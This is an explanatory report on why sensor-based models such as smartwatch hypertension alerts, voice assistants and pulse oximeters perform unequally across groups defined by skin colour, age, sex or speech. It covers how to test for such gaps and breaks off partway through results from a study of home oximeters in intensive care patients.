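# Unequal accuracy across demographic groups in models built on sensor data

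## How a sensor-based model reaches its answer, and where groups can fare differently

A sensor-based model is a computer model whose input is a physical signal from a person, such as light from the skin, the sound of a voice, camera images, or wrist movement. Smartwatches use these models to look for signs of heart disease, phones to count steps, and voice assistants to turn speech into commands. Nearly all of them are built with machine learning. Developers collect many signals, label each one with the answer they believe is correct, and run a training procedure that finds rules for getting from the signal to the label.

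Sensor-based models often work better for some people than for others. A performance gap is a difference between groups in how often a model errs or fails to give a usable answer. The groups may differ in skin colour, age, sex, body size, health or accent. The harm is sometimes small, as when a voice assistant mishears a user, who then has to try again. It can also be serious. *(Un)fair devices* (Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on phones, watches and similar devices, reports that errors in blood oxygen sensors during the COVID-19 pandemic delayed the recognition of dangerously low oxygen in Black and Hispanic patients.

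A sensor-based model goes from the body to an answer in several steps, and a gap in accuracy between groups can arise at each one. A validation paper by Apple (2025) describes the full sequence for a smartwatch feature that notifies wearers if it finds signs of hypertension (chronically high blood pressure). Voice assistants go through much the same steps, and research on them provides the better experiments for some steps.

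### From heartbeat to notification

Each heartbeat sends blood into the small vessels of the wrist, and how they respond gives some information about blood pressure. That response differs between people. Apple found that its feature detects hypertension more often in people aged 60 and over, and suggests this may be because their disease is more advanced or their blood vessels are in a different state. If that is right, part of the gap would remain even with a perfect sensor.

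The watch shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, a method called photoplethysmography (PPG). Factors other than blood also affect the measurement. Pigment absorbs some of the light, so the same pulse can produce a weaker signal in darker skin, and a loose strap on a thin wrist lets the sensor shift. The review by Yfantidou and colleagues also cites a wrist-worn blood pressure device that got poorer signals from overweight people, who have more tissue over the artery.

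The watch records a minute of signal about every two hours and uses it only if the motion sensor indicates that the wearer is sitting still. The software later drops samples taken during sleep, because the developers trained the model on data from waking hours. These filters improve the average reading, but they also affect how many readings each person has. Someone with a tremor, or with a job that allows little sitting, will presumably have fewer, perhaps too few for the model to give an answer. Coverage, the share of attempts that yield a usable reading, can therefore differ between groups even where accuracy does not.

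Apple's trial gives a hint of this. It enrolled 2,229 people and analyzed data from 1,863. People with the two darkest skin types on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale made up 15.1% of those enrolled but 12.2% of those analyzed, which means about a third of them were left out, compared with about one in seven of everyone else. The sensor may not be the cause, since Apple also excluded people with too few cuff readings or serious breaches of the study's rules. The table with these figures also has an error somewhere, because its percentages for women imply that more women were analyzed than enrolled.

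A voice assistant responds only after a small, always-running model detects the wake word, a set phrase. López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, point out that this model has only a short stretch of speech to analyze, which can make it less reliable for children, older adults and people with regional or non-native accents. When the model misses the wake word, users have to repeat themselves, and a test based only on transcripts will not include those misses.

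The filtered signal is still a long series of numbers. A feature extractor condenses it into a shorter list of characteristics, called features, and later steps can't recover what it drops. Apple's extractor learned its features from a large set of unlabeled watch recordings, so it presumably describes the pulses that were common there best. Research on speech provides direct evidence of how much this step can matter. In *Tiny, Always-on and Fragile*, Hutiri, Ding and colleagues (2022) ran 17,280 training experiments on keyword spotting, in which a model on a small device detects a few set words. Among other things, they varied the features, using either a map of the sound's energy across pitch bands or a further compression of that map. On one set of English recordings, lightweight models were more accurate for women with the plain map and for men with the compressed version. On the German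 and French sets, accuracy was higher for men with both.

The model itself then turns the features into a score. The watch uses a set of simple linear models, trained on recordings from people who also measured their blood pressure at home with a cuff. A model can be less accurate for a group if the group was rare in the training data, if its cuff readings (the labels) were inaccurate, or if the model is too small to capture patterns particular to that group. Hutiri and colleagues found that gaps between men and women tended to be larger and more variable in lightweight models and at lower sampling rates. They also pruned models, deleting connections to save memory. Deleting up to half of the connections changed little, but deleting more could lower accuracy and widen the gap dramatically, depending on the settings.

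To decide whether to send a notification, the watch averages its scores over 30 days and compares the average with a single threshold, which Apple chose to keep false alarms rare. In the trial, 41.2% of people with hypertension and 7.7% of those without it would have had a notification. People under 60 and people with a body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) below 30 had fewer correct notifications and fewer false ones. Because everyone has the same threshold, one would expect both differences if a group's scores were generally lower, with or without hypertension.

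*From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), an Apple study of people who stutter, shows how a shared threshold can serve one group worse than another. A voice assistant estimates how likely it is that the speaker has finished, and stops listening once that estimate passes a threshold. A threshold that cut off 3% of requests from the general population cut off 23.8% of requests from 41 people with moderate or severe stutters. Seven of them had more than half of their requests cut off. The likely cause is the block, an often silent struggle to get a sound out, which resembles the end of a sentence. A higher threshold, which the researchers tuned on other people with moderate stutters, reduced the 23.8% to 2.5%. It also raised the median wait after the last word from 0.45 to 2.19 seconds, which most other users would dislike.

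The final decision may depend on several of the model's answers. The watch has a separate alert for irregular heart rhythm. According to the American College of Cardiology, the watch checks about every two hours, checks more often once it finds something irregular, and notifies the wearer if five or six readings within 48 hours are irregular. Requiring several irregular readings reduces false alarms, but it also means that a modest shortage of usable readings can cause missed alerts.

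This last step can also shrink a gap. In the stuttering study, the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words, divided here by the number of words the speaker meant to say) was 4.8% for mild stutters and 49.2% for severe ones. The share of requests that would have led to the wrong action was 4.9% for mild stutters and 18.4% for severe ones, presumably because the system can often identify a command despite a few word errors.

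### Error, shift and drift

To describe where an accuracy gap comes from, let X be the true signal (such as the actual pulse), X* the signal the sensor records, Y the label, A the person's group, and t time. P(Y | X) is the probability of each possible label given the true signal.

- *Systematic error* is the average amount by which a sensor reads too high or too low, the mean of X* − X. A bathroom scale that shows a kilo too much every morning has it.
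- *Noise* is the scatter of the readings around their average, the spread of X* − X. A scale with this fault shows 69, 71 and 70 kilos within a minute.
- *Differential measurement error* is systematic error or noise that differs between groups, so that P(X* | X, A) depends on A. A watch that fits large wrists and slides about on small ones is an example.
- *Covariate shift* is a difference in how common various inputs are, while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same: P(X | A) depends on A, but P(Y | X, A) does not. Children may ask a voice assistant for songs more often than adults do, but the request means the same from either.
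- *Concept difference* is a relation between signal and correct answer that differs between groups at one time, so that P(Y | X, A) depends on A. A second of silence means "finished" from most speakers and often does not from a person who stutters.
- *Concept drift* is a relation between signal and correct answer that changes over time, so that P(Y | X) at time t depends on t. After a knee injury, a shuffle that used to mean "standing about" may mean "walking".

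One of these can produce another, because the model never receives X, only X*. Suppose that the true signal settles the probability of each answer in the same way for everyone, and that the sensor's error carries no further information about the answer. Then

P(Y | X*, A) = Σ P(Y | X) · P(X | X*, A),

where the sum runs over all the true signals that might lie behind a reading. The last factor depends on the group whenever the sensor errs differently for different groups. A concept difference can thus appear in the recordings although there is none in the bodies. If an oxygen sensor reads three points too high in one group only, a reading of 92 may call for treatment there and not elsewhere.

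Equal measurement error doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, because accuracy also depends on how common each true signal is within a group. Khani and Liang (2019) showed in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that the same amount of noise in everyone's data can produce unequal losses between groups, even with unlimited data.

Apple's trial appears to contain a covariate shift. Its Asian participants were younger than the others (43.0 against 50.9 years on average) and had a lower BMI, and the feature is less sensitive in younger and leaner people. After adjustment for such differences, the feature performed about as well for Asian participants as for the others. The adjustment helps explain the gap but does not remove it for the people who wear the watch.

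### Two uses of "concept drift"

The review by Yfantidou and colleagues attributes biased sensor signals to measurement inaccuracies or "concept drift within signal patterns". Most of its examples involve differences between people, which can affect accuracy even if nothing has changed since the developers trained the model. Motion sensors may detect the gait of older people less accurately because gait changes with age. A necklace that detects eating works less well for people with a high BMI, partly because its proximity sensor sits at a different distance from the neck.

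In machine learning, "concept drift" usually refers to a change over time. The review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines it as a change in the joint probability of signal and answer. This probability at time t is the product of P(X) and P(Y | X), so drift can come from either factor. A change in P(X) alone is called virtual drift, and a change in P(Y | X) is called real drift. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) calls virtual drift "covariate drift" and real drift "concept shift", while the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that "concept drift" sometimes means real drift only. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) distinguishes all of these from "dataset shift", a mismatch between training and testing data. From here on, this report uses "concept drift" only for a change in P(Y | X) over time, and "concept difference"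 for a difference in P(Y | X) between groups at one time.

Software that monitors a model for drift compares new data with old, so it can't detect a gap between groups that was already there at release. Drift itself can also be hard to detect. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) points out that virtual drift can be detected without labels but real drift typically requires them, and data from a watch seldom has labels. A difference between groups can also become drift in one person's data, as when someone wears the same kind of watch from age 55 to 75 and moves from one age group to another.

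### Seven sources of harm

Sensor error is only one way in which a model can come to treat groups unequally. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, distinguish seven:

- historical bias: the data are accurate, but the world they reflect leads the model to harmful results;
- representation bias: some people are rare in the training data, or missing;
- measurement bias: features or labels are poor stand-ins for the thing that matters, or poorer for some groups;
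- aggregation bias: one model serves groups that need different ones;
- learning bias: a choice in training, such as a smaller model, widens gaps;
- evaluation bias: the test data do not resemble the users;
- deployment bias: people use the system differently from the way its designers had in mind.

Only measurement bias concerns the sensor itself. According to Suresh and Guttag, one way it can arise is when measurement accuracy varies across groups, which is also called differential measurement error. They warn that more data will probably not fix the problem, because the new data are measured in the same faulty way.

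Accuracy can also differ between groups when their data are measured in different ways, which can happen with consumer devices because people own different ones. Yfantidou, Sermpezis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics*, examined MyHeart Counts, a large US study whose participants used their own phones and watches. About 46% of the men had at least one entry from a watch, compared with 28% of the women, and a phone misses the steps its owner takes without it. The same data show representation bias, with about one woman for every five men.

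Sensors contribute indirectly to aggregation bias and learning bias. When sensor error differs between groups, a single shared model can be wrong for some of them, as the formula above implies. Small devices also force developers towards small models, which, according to Suresh and Guttag, tend to keep frequent patterns in the data and lose rare ones.

### Why the gaps are hard to see

Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2023) point out in *FairComp* that skin tone is fairly easy to make out in a picture and much harder to make out in sensor measurements. Anyone who looks through a set of photographs can notice that nearly all the faces are pale. Suresh and Guttag cite a count in which dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of two common sets of face images. Such an imbalance can't be seen by looking through pulse recordings, and unless somebody noted skin colour, age and weight at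 the time of recording, it may be impossible to divide the results by group later.

Errors are as hard to see in sensor data as the groups are. Most people would notice if a photograph of a dog were labeled "cat", but few could tell from the acceleration of a wrist that its wearer was climbing stairs. A change in heart rate, an example from the *(Un)fair devices* review, may come from alcohol or stress, and no one can tell which from the signal alone. Errors are therefore found mainly by comparing the model's output with a reference measurement, a more trusted reading taken at the same moment, such as the cuff reading in Apple's trial.

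A model can pick up information in sensor data that a human reviewer cannot. Step counts correlate strongly with sex, height and weight, and more detailed signals predict more. Yfantidou and colleagues trained a model on the MyHeart Counts step data without giving it anyone's sex, weight or state of health. Its predictions still carried over differences between those groups, and for people with hypertension they introduced a difference that was barely present in the data.

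## How to test whether a group gets worse results

Studies disagree on whether speech recognition software makes more errors on women's speech than on men's. Some find that it does, some find the opposite, and some find both, depending on the subgroup. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) suspect that much of the disagreement comes from how researchers compare the groups, since different methods can lead to different conclusions from the same recordings. A careful tester first chooses the groups and the error that matters, then counts the attempts that produced no answer. The tester then averages within each person before averaging across people, computes the gap between groups with its uncertainty, and only then looks at combinations of groups.

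### Groups, errors and coverage

The tester should choose the groups before seeing any results, because people can be divided in so many ways that some division will show a gap by chance. Some traits to test, such as sex, age and race, come from the law, and others come from how the sensor works. *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (Bogen, 2024) gives the examples of accent for voice assistants and hairstyle for face detection. For devices worn on the body, Yfantidou and colleagues recommend adding height, weight and health conditions.

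Overall accuracy is a poor measure for comparing groups, because it depends on how common the condition is in each. Suppose Apple's hypertension feature had the same rates in every group as in its trial, notifying 41.2% of people with hypertension and 7.7% of those without. It would classify about 87% of people correctly in a group where 10% have hypertension, but about 67% in a group where half have it, even though its error rates are the same in both. A better method is to compare the false negative rate (the share of true cases that the test misses) and the false positive rate (the share of healthy people it flags) separately. Which matters more depends on the use. A missed case of low blood oxygen can delay treatment, while a false alarm may require only a second measurement.

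When a device returns a number, such as a heart rate, the average error can mislead. If a watch reads five beats per minute too high for half of a group and five too low for the other half, its average error is zero, so the tester also needs the average size of the errors. Yfantidou and colleagues note that common fairness software, such as AIF360 and FairLearn, has no measures designed for numeric predictions, so testers may have to compute these averages themselves.

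Results should report coverage, the share of readings the device accepts, separately from accuracy. For example, a device might be right in 95% of the readings it accepts for each of two groups, but reject 5% of readings in one group and 20% in the other. It would then give correct answers in about 90% of attempts for the first group (0.95 × 0.95) and 76% for the second (0.80 × 0.95), but a table of accuracy would show no gap. Missing heart-rate data from wrist devices, covered in a later section, raises the same problem.

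Researchers often remove poor signals before testing a model. *Investigation of the Impact of Demographic Imbalance in the Training Data* (Aston, Krishnadas and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, tested how well models detect atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) from pulse signals. It used only signals that a quality index had rated as high quality, so its results show how the models perform on good signals but not whether some groups produce fewer of them.

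A model can also withhold any answer it is unsure of. This usually raises average accuracy, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that it can widen the gap between groups. That could happen, for example, if a model is often confidently wrong about one group, because it would then withhold unsure answers that were right and keep confident ones that were wrong. Withholding answers worked better with models that were equally accurate for all groups when they had to answer every time. It therefore makes sense to test a model twice, once with every answer included and once with the unsure ones withheld.

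### Count people, not recordings

Recordings from one person resemble each other, so a tester learns much less from a thousand recordings of ten people than from a thousand recordings of a thousand people. Pooling the recordings can also distort the average. For example, if one speaker in a group of ten contributes 910 recordings with an error rate of 5%, and the other nine contribute 10 each with an error rate of 25%, the pooled error rate is 6.8%. Averaging within each speaker and then across speakers gives 23%, which is much closer to what a typical member of the group experiences. Herron and colleagues recommend this second calculation and note that many published studies don't use it.

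The number of people also decides how small a gap the test can detect. With n people in each of two groups, and a spread (standard deviation) of s between people, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of s√(2/n). To detect a true gap of d reliably, d has to be larger than that standard error by a certain factor, which leads to

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d².

Here z_a depends on how often the tester will accept a false alarm, and z_b on how often the test should detect a real gap. The usual choices are 95% confidence, meaning a false alarm in 5% of tests where there is no gap, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size d. For a two-sided test, which looks for a gap in either direction, z_a is 1.96 and z_b is 0.84. Herron and colleagues treat a spread of 0.15 between speakers and a gap of 0.10 in word error rate as reasonable. With these values,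 the formula gives about 35 people per group. (They call the test one-sided, but a one-sided test has a z_a of 1.645 and would need only about 28.) Halving the gap quadruples the number, so a gap of 0.05 needs about 142 people per group.

More recordings per person help only up to a point. The variance of a person's measured average is s² + e²/m, where e is the spread between recordings from the same person and m is the number of recordings. Extra recordings shrink only the second term. For example, if e is 0.30 and the other values stay as above, the test needs 177 people per group with one recording each, 50 with ten each, and 37 with a hundred each. Even with unlimited recordings it would need 36, because people differ from each other.

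A large set of signals can come from very few patients in a particular group, as a study by Aston and colleagues shows. They drew on 4.9 million half-minute signals from 6,131 intensive care patients and used 5,000 for each ethnic group, divided into five equal parts. Only 2,608 usable signals from Hispanic patients showed atrial fibrillation, and in two of the five parts all such signals came from a single patient, which the researchers call "not ideal". With two of the three methods, models trained and tested only on Hispanic patients were right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models may well work badly for Hispanic patients, but unusual signals from one or two patients could produce the same figure.

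### The gap and its uncertainty

A gap in accuracy between groups is hard to interpret without a margin of error. With 36 people per group and a standard deviation of 0.15 in per-person accuracy, the 95% margin on the gap is about plus or minus 7 percentage points. If the measured gap is 10 points, the true gap could be anywhere from 3 to 17. A measured gap of 4 points is compatible with no gap but also with one of 11 points, so "no significant difference" would be a weak reason to call the system fair.

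When there are many groups, results are often summarized as the difference between the best group and the worst. This exaggerates the true gap, because chance helps determine which groups come out best and worst. If ten groups of 36 people all had the same true error rate, the best and worst results would still differ by nearly 8 points on average. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common summaries, including some in open-source fairness tools, also exaggerate gaps because they don't account for the uncertainty in each group's result.

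The variance between groups can be corrected for noise by subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance and setting any negative result to zero. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023), a set of workshop slides, traces this method to a 1954 paper by Cochran. Suppose four groups have error rates of 10, 12, 14 and 20%, which gives an observed variance of 18.7. With 36 people in each group, the standard error is 2.5 points, its square is 6.25, and the corrected variance is 12.4. With only 9 people in each, the standard error is 5 points, its square is 25, and the corrected variance is set to zero. The groups may still differ, but a test this small can't distinguish their differences from noise.

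### Combinations of groups

Comparing groups by one trait at a time can mislead when traits are correlated. Herron and colleagues ran three speech recognition models on Fair-speech, a collection of voice commands from 593 paid speakers. Men's error rate was about twice women's, and people aged 31 to 45 had more errors than any other age group. The researchers were suspicious of the age result because voices change little in middle age. Men in the collection were also much more likely than women to be Black. When the researchers compared only groups that were alike in every other recorded trait, the average gaps by age and sex disappeared, but Black speakers still had more errors than average and White speakers fewer.

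This is good evidence that sex was not the main reason for the original gap. Sex may still matter, because women had many more errors than men in some combinations and far fewer in others, and these differences can cancel out in an average. The men in the collection still got worse transcripts. The raw comparison shows which group gets worse results, and the adjusted one helps to explain why, which is the subject of the section "How to find the cause of a gap".

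Testing combinations of traits requires many more people. Two sexes, three age bands and four bands of skin colour make 24 groups, which at 36 people each requires 864 people. If the tester compares each group with the average at the usual 5% false alarm rate, about one group will look different by chance. Dividing the 5% among the 24 tests makes this unlikely, but raises the number of people needed to about 70 per group.

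Extreme results in small groups need caution. Whisper, one of the three models, had its worst error rate in a group of Native Hawaiian speakers, which surprised the researchers. They had used the size formula to decide which groups were large enough, and the formula requires fewer people when the gap is larger. A group is therefore more likely to qualify if chance has inflated its gap. Choosing d in advance, as the smallest gap worth acting on, avoids this problem.

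Merging rare groups into "other" gives a larger sample but can hide a badly served group among well served ones, and leaving rare groups out hides them completely. According to Bogen, New York City's law on automated hiring tools lets auditors exclude any category with less than 2% of the data.

Herron and colleagues recommend removing speakers with extreme error rates, and they dropped anyone more than three standard deviations from the average, as well as noisy recordings. Removing those speakers is doubtful here because the people a system fails most badly may be the ones the test should find. But a few broken recordings can spoil a small group's average, so it seems safer to report the results both with and without the extreme speakers.

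### Where the group labels come from

All of this requires knowing who belongs to which group, and the maker of a device often doesn't. Bogen describes five ways to get this information or do without it:

- *Asking people.* Experts strongly recommend this, but response rates tend to be low. Members of groups that data collection has harmed in the past may refuse more often, which can skew the result. Some companies ask only a sample of users, or a paid panel.
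- *Observing or inferring.* Someone judges by appearance, or software estimates the trait from other data, as US lenders do when they estimate race from surname and address. In health care, observers' judgments have differed from people's own answers in up to 66% of cases. An inference can also reveal what a person wanted to keep private, and European and Californian privacy law may treat it as personal data.
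- *Using a proxy.* The tester compares, for example, users in different postcodes without assigning a race to anyone. This exposes less about individuals, but the result is about places.
- *Linking datasets.* Another dataset may already contain the trait. Matching the two usually requires names or other identifiers, which adds to the privacy risk.
- *Looking for clusters.* Software searches for sets of people with poor results, without using any demographic labels. Someone still has to work out what the people in a cluster have in common.

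Wrong demographic labels can distort the measured accuracy gap between groups. If two groups are equally large and a random 20% of each carry the other's label, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 6. Labeling errors that are not random can also make the gap appear too large.

To reduce the risk to privacy, a separate team can hold the labels, replace names with codes, release only group averages and delete the data after the test. Another option is differential privacy, which adds random noise to the data or results so that nobody can learn much about any one person. The noise obscures results most for small groups, which are often the ones the test is meant to protect.

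### How often researchers run such tests

For their review *(Un)fair devices*, Yfantidou and colleagues screened 957 papers published from 2018 to 2025 in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Interactive, Mobile, Wearable and Ubiquitous Technologies*, a leading journal on phones, wearables and similar technology. All 957 mentioned both machine learning and words such as "bias", "fair" or "equal", but only 89 measured differences in performance by a trait such as age, sex, race, weight or health. Those 89 were about 5% of everything the journal published in those years. About one paper in ten reported participants' race, and in those papers 89% of participants were White. Fewer than four in ten gave participants' ages.

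The journal is not unusual. In five comparable journals and conferences, 12 of the 514 papers from 2022 met the same criteria. *The State of Algorithmic Fairness in Mobile Human-Computer Interaction* (Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) found 14 such papers among the 261 from another conference from 2017 to 2022, and none of the 14 reported race.

The true figure is probably somewhat higher than 5%, because a keyword search can miss papers and some of the papers in the total had no model to test. The search seems to have worked well, though. When the reviewers read one whole issue of the journal by hand, they found seven qualifying papers, all of which the search had returned.

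Where the test takes place may matter too. Among the 89 papers, about three in ten laboratory studies found no bias, compared with about one in twenty studies done in everyday life. The studies differed in many other ways, but the reviewers think controlled conditions can hide gaps that appear in real use.

### Recording skin colour

Skin colour is often the trait that matters most for sensors that use light, but hospitals rarely record it. Clinicians use race instead, according to *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites*. Researchers often do the same. *Skin Pigmentation Influence on Pulse Oximetry Accuracy*, a review of 37 studies of blood oxygen sensors, found that 11 had classified people by ancestry and only one had used a spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures reflected light.

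Another common choice is the Fitzpatrick skin type, which runs from I (always burns, never tans) to VI (never burns, always tans darkly). A doctor assigns it after asking how the patient's skin reacts to the sun. It was meant for judging doses of ultraviolet light, and according to *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* it correlates poorly with measured skin colour. Instead of asking, many researchers match the skin to a chart of six colours, a method called perceived Fitzpatrick. The newer Monk scale is a similar chart with ten shades.

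A colour meter avoids the human eye. It measures lightness (L*, from 0 for black to 100 for white) and a value for yellowness (b*), and these give the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π.

Skin tone is usually grouped by individual typology angle (ITA) into very light (above 55°), light (41° to 55°), intermediate (28° to 41°), tan (10° to 28°), brown (−30° to 10°) and dark (below −30°). Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 18 has an ITA of about 40°, which is intermediate. Skin with an L* of 35 and a b* of 15 has an ITA of −45°, which is dark.

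Lipnick, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for characterizing skin pigment diversity in research cohorts*, applied these methods to the same 789 people. The share who counted as dark depended heavily on the method:

| Method | Who counts as dark | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived Fitzpatrick | Types V and VI | 26% |
| Race | "Black or African American" | 23% |
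| Monk scale | Three darkest shades | 16% |
| ITA | Below −30° | 14% |
| ITA | Below −50° | 7% |

A study could therefore report that a quarter of its participants had dark skin when only 7% had very dark skin. The proportion also depends on where on the body skin is measured. Lipnick and colleagues found that 13.6% of people had an ITA below −30° on the forehead, but only 5.1% did on the inner upper arm.

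People who judge skin colour by eye often disagree. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025) had three annotators rate photographs of 90 hospital patients. The annotators largely agreed on who was darker than whom, but agreed much less on the exact rating. They also chose the middle of the scale more often than the patients did when rating themselves, which would make the lightest and darkest groups look smaller. *Exploring the impact and influence of melanin on frequency-domain near-infrared spectroscopy measurements* concludes that such scales may help researchers recruit a varied group, but are unsuitable for measuring how well a sensor performs.

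Skin-tone meters can also be inaccurate. Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Skin Tone Differently*, measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices, priced at about $1,500 and $8,500. Each device gave nearly the same reading when it measured a person twice, but the cheaper one's readings of individual typology angle (ITA) were about 36° lower on average, so at least one device had a large systematic error. The cheaper device gave an ITA of −32°, which counts as dark, for a person who reported having very light skin. The researchers had only one unit of each device, so other units may not have the same fault.

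The difference can determine whether a study follows official advice. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration calls for at least 12.5% of participants in tests of blood oxygen sensors to have an ITA below −50°, which means at least seven people in a group of 52. Nine people were below that threshold when measured with the cheaper meter, and two when measured with the more expensive one. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues suggest using more than one method on the same people where possible until there is an agreed standard.

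## Blood oxygen sensors and skin colour

A pulse oximeter is a small clip, usually worn on a fingertip, that uses light to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's hemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Doctors use the reading to decide who needs extra oxygen and who can go home. The reference measurement requires drawing blood from an artery, which is painful and measures saturation at only one moment, so few patients have it. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of emergency patients with chronic lung disease in which only 1.1% had the arterial measurement.

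Clinicians have reported false oximeter readings in people with dark skin since the 1990s, according to Sleep Review. The problem drew attention again in 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues published a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* about hospital patients whose oximeters showed a reassuring oxygen saturation of 92 to 96%. Arterial blood samples showed a saturation below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients, according to *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors. Low blood oxygen that an oximeter misses is called occult, or hidden, hypoxemia.

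Sjoding and colleagues started from the sensor reading and calculated how often true oxygen saturation was lower, so these percentages depend on how common low oxygen was in each group as well as on the sensor. They also grouped patients by race. A cleaner test measures skin colour directly and compares people with the same true saturation.

### From light to a percentage

Blood changes colour as it gives up oxygen. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs much more red light than hemoglobin with it. In the infrared, hemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more, but the difference is smaller. An oximeter therefore has two light-emitting diodes (LEDs), one red (wavelength about 660 nanometres) and one infrared (about 940 nanometres). A detector measures how much of each light passes through the finger or, in some devices, comes back from the skin.

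Skin, bone and resting blood absorb a nearly constant amount. With each heartbeat a little more arterial blood enters the finger, and the light at the detector dims slightly. This pulsing part of the signal carries the information about arterial blood. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part by the steady part. It then divides the red result by the infrared one:

R = (ΔT_red / T_red) / (ΔT_IR / T_IR),

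where ΔT is the change in transmitted light over a heartbeat and T is its average. Engineers call R the ratio of ratios. Dividing by T should cancel anything that dims the light by a fixed fraction, such as a thick finger or a weak LED. If pigment blocked exactly half of the red light, it would halve both ΔT_red and T_red and leave R as it was.

The device still has to turn R into a percentage. To find the conversion, the maker has volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen, records R, and takes arterial blood at the same moments. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, give the usual form of the resulting curve:

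reading = C1 − C2 · R.

With C1 = 110 and C2 = 25, for example, an R of 0.80 gives a reading of 90%. The two constants are the same for every later user, so the reading is right only for people whose R relates to their saturation as it did in the volunteers. (Most heart-rate sensors in watches use green light and need only the timing of the pulse. They have different problems, which the next section covers.)

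### What melanin does to the ratio

Melanin, the main pigment in skin, would cancel out of R if each LED emitted a single wavelength. Benner and colleagues point out that real LEDs spread their light over a band that is typically more than 20 nanometres wide. Melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths in that band more strongly, so the light that gets through the outer skin is shifted towards the longer ones. Blood with oxygen and blood without it absorb the longer red wavelengths more similarly, so R comes out too low and the reading too high. In the example above, a fall in R from 0.80 to 0.76 would raise the reading from 90% to 91%.

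If this explanation is right, recruiting different volunteers for the calibration can't remove the gap. According to Benner and colleagues, about 85% of the volunteers usually have light skin, so the curve fits light skin best. A curve fitted mostly on dark skin would give readings that are too low for people with light skin and cause more false alarms for them.

Putcha and colleagues tested the effect of pigment on two pigs of a breed with dark and pale patches of skin. They placed identical sensors on both, lowered the pigs' oxygen saturation from 100% to about 70%, and drew about ten arterial samples in each run. They discarded one run because the sensors had not stuck well, which left six pairs of recordings. As saturation fell, R, the ratio of the red signal to the infrared signal (each measured as its pulsing part relative to its steady part), rose less steeply under dark skin. This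 was because the red signal was less sensitive to oxygen there, while the infrared signal was largely unaffected. An oximeter that used this R would overestimate saturation by a larger margin as the animal's oxygen fell.

Both patches were on the same animal, with the same lungs and arterial blood, so differences in health between groups of patients can't explain the result. But the experiment used only two pigs, and its sensors measured reflected light, whereas most fingertip clips measure light that passes through the finger. The LEDs were also equally bright on both kinds of skin, which left a weaker signal from the dark patches. The experiment therefore shows that pigment can distort R, but not that the LEDs' broad spectrum is the reason. Light that bounces off the surface without reaching any blood could have a similar effect, since it adds to the steady part of the signal and not to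 the pulse.

Lasers offer a more direct test because they emit a very narrow band of wavelengths. In the pilot study *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, LED oximeters read higher on dark skin than on light skin, and the gap grew as saturation fell. A laser prototype showed almost no difference, reading only slightly lower on dark skin. This is what one would expect if Benner and colleagues are right, but settling the question would take a larger study.

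Benner and colleagues also estimated how much single-wavelength light would help. They used pooled results from hospital studies, in which readings averaged 1.16 points too high for Black patients (with noise of 4.48 points) and 0.44 points too high for white patients (with noise of 3.80). These values imply that, at a reading of 94%, 14% of Black patients and 7% of white patients actually have a saturation below 88%. They then drew a straight line through the two groups' results, extended it to skin with no melanin, and concluded that better light sources could reduce occult hypoxemia by 83% in Black patients and 65% in white patients. I would be wary of these percentages if I were buying such a device, because the line has only two points, the melanin values come from a separate study, and the method attributes the whole difference between the groups to melanin.

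### Five home oximeters on 903 patients

Two of the largest earlier studies of patients, with about 400 people each, reached different conclusions about whether skin colour affects the accuracy of pulse oximeters, and both assessed skin colour subjectively. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, EXAKT, in which skin colour was measured. It tested five cheap models of fingertip oximeter that England's National Health Service had supplied to COVID patients for use at home.

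The patients were 903 adults on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units between June 2022 and August 2024. Intensive care suits such a study because many patients already have a tube in an artery. Staff put two of the five sensor models on fingers of the same hand, waited for the readings to settle, wrote them down and immediately drew blood. They collected 5,656 blood samples and 11,018 sensor readings paired with a blood measurement. The researchers measured skin colour four times per patient on the back of the hand with a spectrophotometer. They also oversampled people with darker skin, so that 150 patients were classed as dark, 305 as brown and 111 as light or very light by individual typology angle (ITA).

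All five models read too high when true saturation was low and too low when it was high. At any given saturation, they also read higher on darker skin. The average difference between a typical dark-skinned patient (ITA −44°) and a typical light-skinned one (ITA 46°) was 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

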